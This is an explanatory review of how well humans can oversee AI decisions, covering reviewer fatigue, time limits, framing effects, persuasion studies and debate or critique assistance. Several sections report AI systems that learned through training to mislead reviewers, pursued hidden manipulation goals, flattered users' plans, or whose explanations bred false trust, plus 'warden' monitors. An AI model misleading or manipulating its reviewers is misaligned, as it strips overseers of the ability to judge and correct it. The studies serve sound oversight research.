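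To judge one request well, a reviewer may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier steps, the tools it has used and the likely consequences. Agents produce this information faster than she can read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who reviewed a long log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

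Published approval rates are scarce. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Either careful review or rubber-stamping could produce that rate. Suppose a user rejects 70 of 1,000 requests, for the same 93% approval rate. If exactly 70 were bad and she rejected those, her oversight was perfect. If 100 were bad and she rejected at random, she stopped about seven of them.

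Mitchell and colleagues suggest better signs of trouble: review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones, or they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are useful but ambiguous, since a reviewer may also speed up because she has learned what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, and propose that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

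Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that overseeing AI erodes the abilities oversight needs. This claim combines fatigue with a slower loss of skill, which are worth distinguishing because a night's sleep can restore a tired reviewer's attention but not a skill she has stopped practising.

Fatigue raises the possibility that asking for more human approvals makes a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A piece of software scores 125 possible actions by a coding agent for risk, lets the low-scoring ones proceed and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer is a formula:

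reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (actions reviewed beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 she sees. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further action, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

If the software sends too little to this reviewer, it lets dangerous actions through by itself. If it sends too much, she is exhausted when many of the dangerous ones arrive. Safety therefore follows an inverted U as the share of actions sent to her increases:

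| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a model, not from observations of people. Turan says that the inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is not true of real reviewers. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Someone overseeing a real agent would probably see a much larger share of harmless requests, and so would also face the problem of rare errors, which the simulation leaves out.

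The model still shows that a gradual decline in the reviewer's reliability, without any sudden failure, is enough to make extra review harmful. The model's practical advice depends on how quickly real reviewers tire, which Turan proposes to measure next.

### Thirty-six seconds a file

Even a caseworker who never tired could run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the total time available. Suppose the county's AI now revises every resident's hours twice a month. That makes 4,000 decisions, and the caseworkers have 40 hours to review them. If they look at every decision, each gets 36 seconds.

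Patent examiners show what can happen when people have less time for each decision. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Promoted examiners have, if anything, more experience, so experience does not seem to make up for the lost time. The rise in grants and drop in validity also suggest that hurried examiners become more lenient, rather than only making more mistakes in both directions.

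The county could review every file briefly or some files thoroughly. The better choice depends on the shape of the curve that relates time to detection. Suppose 5% of the decisions are bad, which is 200 of the 4,000, and that a caseworker who spends t minutes on a bad one detects it with this probability:

detection = 1 − exp(−t / 10)

In 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, she detects 5.8% of bad decisions, which is about 12 of the 200 across all 4,000 files. If she and her colleagues instead spend ten minutes on each file, they have time for 240. A random 240 files contain about 12 bad decisions, and the caseworkers detect 63% of those, or between seven and eight. Reviewing every file briefly catches more because, under this formula, the first minute on a file adds more to the chance of detection than the tenth.

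Now suppose that nobody can see any error until she has spent two minutes reading the file. Detection is zero up to two minutes, and after that it is:

detection = 1 − exp(−(t − 2) / 10)

This has the same form as the speed-accuracy trade-off equation, with accuracy at chance for the first two minutes. A 36-second review now catches nothing. Ten-minute reviews of 240 files still catch between six and seven bad decisions.

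| Minutes per file | Files reviewed | Bad decisions caught, no reading time needed | Bad decisions caught, two minutes' reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 11.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 800 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 480 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 240 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 120 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

With reading time included, the best choice is to spend a little under eight minutes on each of about 310 files, which catches 6.8 bad decisions. Anything from five to ten minutes does nearly as well, but the time per file should stay well above two minutes. The last column rises and then falls as the caseworkers review more files, forming an inverted U like Turan's even without fatigue.

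The reading time also limits how many files a fixed staff can usefully split its time among. If 40 hours are split equally among 1,200 decisions, each file gets two minutes, and above that number the caseworkers catch nothing. Detection declines gradually before that point and is already down to about 2% at 1,100 decisions, because each file then gets only a few seconds beyond the two minutes.

*Flow-by-Flow* notes that institutions observe only the errors that reviewers catch. If caseworkers approve all 4,000 decisions after 36 seconds each, the records show complete human review and no errors, so a county official might not notice any errors the caseworkers missed.

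Thoroughly reviewing a sample can also show how reliable the AI is. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that about 67 audits without an error are needed to certify an error rate below 4.5%. The usual rule is that if n random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1.25% for 240 perfect checks. Since ten-minute reviews detect only 63% of bad decisions under the first formula, the county could rule out only rates above about 2%. Sampling would also leave 3,760 residents with no human check on their hours, which some might reasonably consider unfair even if it caught more errors overall.

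The curve would differ between real files, because some take longer to check than others. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that the length of an AI's output doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to check. A short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check. A specialist might assess a claim in minutes that would take a novice days. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 372 families of problems, and says mathematicians cannot study such manuscripts as fast as AI produces them.

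A caseworker might spot a missing signature in ten seconds. Choosing between the widow and the man with the daughter might take her an hour, and there is no error to find. The formulas describe only how often a caseworker finds a definite fault. No study appears to have measured how long she needs to form a considered view of a value-laden choice.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, combined volume and speed. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average.

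The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each team could spend more than two hours on a target. Officers may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. But if a few people approved the whole list on the day, they had about as long for each target as the county's caseworkers have for a file.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir disputes this and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the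 strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

These accounts describe different failures of oversight. If the intelligence was out of date and nothing in the file showed it, an officer with a whole day to decide might also have approved the strike. If officers ignored a warning, the failure was one of attention or authority. If officers trusted the system because they had no time to check it, the number of targets is a large part of the explanation. Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with all three accounts. The Pentagon's investigation might show which account is right, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

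## How does the way a choice is presented change whether people can judge it?

Even a caseworker with a whole day for one file may approve an allocation presented one way and reject it presented another, although it is equally good or bad either way. The file may show one resident's hours alone or compare them with a neighbour's. It may describe a cut as three hours lost or nine hours kept, and the AI may add an argument for its proposal.

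### One at a time or side by side

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more. This last difference could have been due to chance, but the reversal between the two settings was much too large to be explained by chance.

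Hsee argues that most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary unless they can compare it with another dictionary, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one option therefore judge it mainly by the features they can assess without a comparison. In another experiment, students set salaries for two programmers. One had near-perfect grades but had written only 10 programs in the language the job required, and the other had average grades but had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered clearly more if it was the one with better grades, while those who saw both offered slightly more to the one with more experience.

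Hsee and Zhang later extended this idea in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010). They argued that people are sensitive to the size of a value when they see it beside another value, know what values are usual, or have an innate sense of what is good or bad, as they do with temperature.

Suppose the county's AI can offer a resident eight hours a week from one regular carer, or eleven hours from a changing group of carers. A new caseworker who sees only the eight-hour plan will like the regular carer but have little idea whether eight hours is generous. If she sees both plans, she will easily notice that the first provides three fewer hours. An experienced caseworker may not need the comparison, because she knows that people with similar needs usually get between nine and twelve hours. Anyone can tell, without a comparison or training, that a bedroom at 8°C is too cold or that a man should not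 wait six hours to use the toilet. A proposal is therefore easier to judge alone when it describes what the hours would mean for the resident instead of giving only a number.

A reviewer can also get the missing knowledge from the page in front of her. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD players, one that had better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure that few of them understood, and the group's preference reversed in the usual way. When he told other students that most players ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst), the reversal disappeared, and they preferred the player with better sound in both settings. The county could do the same by printing the usual range of hours next to each proposal.

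Seeing options together doesn't always reveal the right answer. Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White about settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements side by side, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. Bazerman and other colleagues later found the same pattern when business students judged job offers, and Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many more reversals. People notice the extra $100 when they compare the settlements and the inequality when they see only one. Both are reasonable concerns, so the reversal alone can't show which judgement was better.

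Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether people's judgments are reliable either when they see options together or when they see them separately. A comparison can make a trivial difference look important. For example, a caseworker comparing a plan that gives ten hours of care with one that gives ten and a quarter may choose the longer plan, even though the resident would be happier with the regular carer provided by the shorter one.

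Whoever designs the display can exploit this. Hsee advises a manufacturer to invite comparison if its product is better in ways that are hard to judge alone, and to avoid it if the product is better only in obvious ways. A company that sold the county an allocation system would have the same choice.

### Lives saved or lives lost

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem about a deadly disease that became the standard example of a framing effect, in which describing the same options differently changes what people choose. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave a version of the problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

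In their version, the disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with Programme A described as one under which 600 people will die. The results below also include a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

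| Participants | Chose the gamble when the text said "saved" | Chose the gamble when the text said "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Because participants were randomly assigned one wording or the other, the two groups of philosophers should have had much the same views. The gap of 47 percentage points therefore implies that at least 47% of them would have chosen the risky programme under one wording and the safe one under the other. Researchers can calculate this without knowing which choice is correct, so framing is one of the few influences on value-laden choices that they can measure cleanly. But the result shows only that the philosophers' choices were unstable, not that they were wrong, since a reasonable person could defend either programme.

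Some researchers doubt that choosing differently under different wordings shows unstable judgment. Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, the two wordings describe different programmes, and choosing differently makes sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would presumably know that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected them as much as it affected non-experts. They also point out that people who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split, although the meaning of the sentences had not changed. They allow that some other explanation might make the choices rational.

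Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects were as susceptible to them as those who did not, and so were the 13% who claimed expertise on the subject. They told half of all participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer, but the wording affected them as much as the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite work by Reyna and colleagues, who found that the wording of the disease problem affected intelligence analysts more than college students.

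The order in which people see cases matters too. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. When they repeated the test for their later paper, 24% of participants who saw the switch first rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. Philosophers were again no more consistent than other academics.

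In 2012, the order of the cases had also affected whether philosophers accepted the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The later study did not replicate this result, as 59% accepted the principle after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of order on judgments about individual cases is better established. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that other researchers have confirmed it, and *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2023) also cites a 2020 study by Wiegmann and colleagues.

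Expertise helped the programmers who looked for silent defects, but they could test the code, while a philosopher comparing two ways of saving 200 lives has no such test. A geriatrician might notice that a file omits a stroke and still respond differently to "three hours lost" and "nine hours kept". However, the philosophers judged brief hypothetical cases, and nobody seems to have tried the experiment on professionals with real files.

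### A model that learned to look right

In the examples so far, an experimenter chose the wording, but an AI system can also learn which presentations win approval. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models to earn high scores from automatic stand-ins for human raters, then compared how accurately people judged the models' answers before and after this training.

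In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process), much more than most people can read in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on the argument. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a stand-in built for that task and one with a general stand-in.

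| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models at the tasks, but it made them better at inventing or selecting evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. After training, reviewers still used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

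Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The stand-in raters never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the general stand-in raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

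This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it casts much less doubt on the measurements of how reviewers performed. They approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. A developer might produce such a model by accident, as Wen and colleagues seem to have done, or on purpose.

Explanations from later models can also lead people to trust an AI more than they should. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, accepted more of its answers. Participants who saw one of the other explanation formats were better calibrated, but each condition had only 25 people, so the comparison is rough.

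### Advice on right and wrong

A caseworker who disagrees with an allocation may be able to discuss it with the AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a conversation can change moral judgments. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Ratings in the lenient conversations fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the strict conversations rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics.

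Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle, so drift could explain the change in ratings. The neutral conversations were a poor check on this because their ratings started at an average of about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also found no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders.

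Larger studies point the same way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model that favoured moral rules moved towards rules by about three-quarters of a standard deviation relative to a control group, and those who talked to one that favoured the best overall outcome moved towards outcomes by about two-thirds. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that about a third of participants reversed their answer to a trolley problem after reading an AI's counterargument, but it did not test whether a person's counterargument would have had the same effect. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, did compare robot and human advisers. Advice to minimise deaths moved the cadets' judgements in that direction, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of adviser.

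It is easier to change how people rate advice than what they do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than a human adviser's, but donated similar amounts. The average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences are small enough to be chance.

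The AI in that experiment had no goal of its own. When asked the question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. In 87% of conversations it also endorsed what the person already planned, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that flatters people like this may change few decisions, but it would be useless to a caseworker who needed to be told she was wrong.

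People can learn to distrust an AI that gives wrong answers if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science and logic questions with an AI. For some participants, the AI argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. For others, it argued for the right one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time in the fifth, compared with 67% for the AI that had been right. Without that feedback, the rates were 48% for the AI that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right.

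Choices that depend on values rarely come with such feedback. The caseworker may learn that the widow fell again, but that doesn't tell her whether it was wrong to give the hours to the man with the daughter. She is in much the same position as the participants who never saw the answers.

### Worse than guessing, even on easy decisions

Complexity and lack of time at worst reduce a reviewer to guessing, but a misleading presentation can make her less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues' reviewers were wrong on 58.5% of the two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In signal detection terms, a reviewer's d′ is negative when she rejects good decisions more often than bad ones.

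When reviewers are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose each reviewer is right 41.5% of the time, every case is equally misleading, and reviewers err independently. A majority vote would then be right only 28% of the time with 11 reviewers and about 4% of the time with 101. In practice, some cases would mislead people more than others, so a panel would do well on some and very badly on the rest.

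Presentation can also make people misjudge easy choices. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dishes at a time judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Anyone who saw both could work out that the second set contained everything in the first. For the same reason, a caseworker who can usually judge files with four conflicts might misjudge a file with one. Her evaluability frontier depends on how the files are presented, so it can move when the county changes its forms.

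Better presentation can improve people's judgement without giving them more ability or time. Hsee's students needed one extra sentence about the usual range of distortion. The county could show each proposal beside those for two residents with similar needs. Debate between AI systems likewise lets a judge compare the case for each answer. The county could also word every change both ways, as hours lost and hours kept. Philosophers who knew about framing were still susceptible to it, so changing the forms would probably help more than warning caseworkers about bias.

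### Would a persuasive enough AI create a threshold?

If an AI became persuasive enough to get people to approve anything, their approval would no longer depend on whether a decision was good. They would lose the ability to judge easy decisions as well as hard ones. This could plausibly happen, but it need not happen suddenly.

Suppose a caseworker reviews an AI's allocations, half of which are bad. The caseworker approves 80% of the good ones while the AI gradually learns to make the bad ones more convincing.

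| Bad allocations approved | Verdicts correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 42.5% | −0.8 |

Her sensitivity passes through zero without a jump. Zero is still a special point, unlike an 80% standard the county might choose, because below zero the county would do better to toss a coin than to rely on her. The table also assumes that the AI improves the appearance of bad allocations only. If it made good and bad allocations look better by the same amount, her d′ would not change, and the county could correct for this by telling her to be stricter.

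The experiments so far suggest that persuasion works by degrees. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the tasks, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and people made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time. That figure includes people who might have made the same choice anyway. Giving the AI details of each person's personality and knowledge did not make it significantly more successful.

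Other participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them of manipulation. The warden was the weaker model, but it cut the manipulative AI's success rate to 30.4%. In simulations where AI models also played the people, wardens much less capable than the manipulator still cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. If persuasion had a threshold that depended on being more capable than the defender, a weaker warden should have helped little.

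The warden also made people too suspicious. When the AI was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation, and its protective effect was too small to rule out chance. This matters for value-laden choices because an honest adviser has to discuss trade-offs. The way a choice is presented may also affect wardens. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered language models' moral judgements.

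In the simulations, the manipulator's success rate without a warden ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the situation and the models. A more persuasive AI would therefore probably mislead reviewers on some kinds of decision well before others. This evidence comes from short conversations, and future systems may be much more persuasive than those studied. No published experiment appears to have raised an AI's persuasive skill in small steps and measured people's sensitivity at each step, so sensitivity could still drop steeply at some level of skill.

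The county can also limit how much an AI says. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the AI's answer. If the AI could submit only a number of hours and a standard list of facts, it would have far fewer ways to persuade a caseworker. But she would not see its reasons, so she would have no chance to notice that it had ignored the daughter's lost wages.

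## How far do tools, AI assistance and training move the frontier?

An AI's reasons can mislead a caseworker, but they can also show her something she would have missed. Assistance means any tool, critique, debate or AI advice given to a human reviewer, and most kinds replace a hard task with an easier one. A critique lists alleged faults, so the caseworker can check those instead of searching a 40-page file. In a debate, she relies on each AI system to expose the other's mistakes. Splitting a task gives her parts small enough to judge. An evidence search finds the passages that bear on a question and leaves the conclusion to her. A proof checker verifies the proof for her, as long as someone can specify exactly what it has to establish.

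### Critiques and debates

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when an AI model supplied critiques. OpenAI's later CriticGPT outperformed individual people at finding bugs in code. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more faults also tends to invent more, so reviewers still have to tell the real faults from the invented ones.

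In experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up, and people answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. In both studies the judges mainly lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the story, whereas a caseworker often has the whole file and still can't tell whether an allocation is good.

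In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

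| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate clearly beat the single adviser for mainstream judges, but its advantage for sceptical judges could be due to chance. The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it correctly contradicted judges who had started out wrong, 75% of them ended up right. When it wrongly contradicted judges who had started out right, only 49% of them stayed right.

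Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people are and whether they are right. Zero is perfect, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After a single adviser they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said "50%".

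A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a significant gain from debate in experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Judges who read a short debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Going by the percentages, only about 90 people judged the debates, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the single-adviser group, so some of its gain may be regression towards the mean.

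Pooling judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Here too, confident judgements were more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were right. People gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 28% of these judgements, and 75% of those were right. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to somebody with more time. AI judges gained much less consistently from debate, and some became less accurate, so replacing the human judge with a cheaper model may lose the benefit.

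### Two kinds of help on eight kinds of question

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of assistance, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

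In the first kind of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined the parts into a final answer for the person to review.

Overall, people were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the split task. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time on its own. The averages conceal much larger changes on particular kinds of question, shown here for the 3,163 questions that the researchers kept for testing:

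| What people judged | No help | List of answers | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether law or medicine calls for treating groups differently | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| Whether an AI agent was sabotaging its task | 61% | 66% | 72% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| Statements about different cultures | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
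| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| Whether an AI's last message was deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Factual questions that need a search | 80% | 53% | 77% |

The largest gain was on questions about treating groups differently, where the answer often depends on a law or medical fact that most people don't know. The largest loss was on factual questions, where the list cut accuracy by 26.3 percentage points across the full set. Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote those lists. Some unaided participants may have looked the answers up, though the researchers do not know how many did. If so, participants given the list may have relied on its three plausible guesses instead of looking up the answer.

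Most worryingly, the help made people less accurate on questions the AI got wrong on its own, where a human reviewer is most useful. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the split task. On questions the AI got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively.

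Out of 1,000 such questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Unaided people would correct 127 of those mistakes, and people with the list would correct only 71. The list would hardly change people's overall accuracy, because they would also agree with more of Sonnet's right answers. A county that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore see little sign that its caseworkers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors. Similarly, when a detailed plan for the household robot was unsafe, people recognised this 89.7% of the time without help, but only 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the split task.

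The list often contained the right answer. But when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and another option on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deception and 16% on users' preferences. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it. The arguments that led Sonnet to the wrong answer may also have convinced them. The split task often left people with little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing for the person to answer in 86.5% of sessions.

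These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and have no record that people were randomly assigned to them, so the people who had help may have differed from those who didn't. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot's tasks without help and only 13 answering the questions about treating groups differently. Sonnet wrote all the lists and Gemini split all the tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two kinds of help comes from the model.

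Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested many automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. On average, even the best rule for each combination of dataset and method did 0.3 points worse than always relying on whichever side was better overall.

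### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a form of help that avoids much of this problem. Their participants checked whether sentences written by Google's AI were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

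The only version that significantly improved accuracy on those sentences showed people the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. They were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people with no help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

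Hiding the verdict lowered people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got right. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% on those sentences, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. If the county's AI were almost never wrong, showing the verdict would give higher accuracy, but the caseworkers would then add very little, and the county might be better off using their time elsewhere.

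Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, showing people two complete arguments for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help people when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect people ignored it. This fits poorly with the results of Rahman and colleagues, but their judges could ask questions over three rounds. Being able to question the debaters may matter as much as hearing both sides.

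Combining people and AI worked better here than in the study by Shi and colleagues. The AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when it decided the sentences it was confident about and groups of people with evidence voted on the other 280. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good predictor of its errors, and because people did not find the same sentences hard. The method would not catch mistakes the AI was confident about, since nobody would review them.

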